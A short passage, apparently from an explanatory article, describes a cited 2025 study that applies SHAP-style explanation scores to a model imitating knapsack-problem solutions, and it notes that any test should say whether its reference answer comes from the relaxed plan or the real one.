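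Afifi cites a 2025 study by Garn and Amirghasemi on the knapsack problem, which is to choose which items to pack within a weight limit. The study applies SHAP-style scores to a model trained to imitate the solutions. As with the parcels in the van, anyone running a test on this problem would have to state whether the known answer comes from the relaxed plan or the real one.
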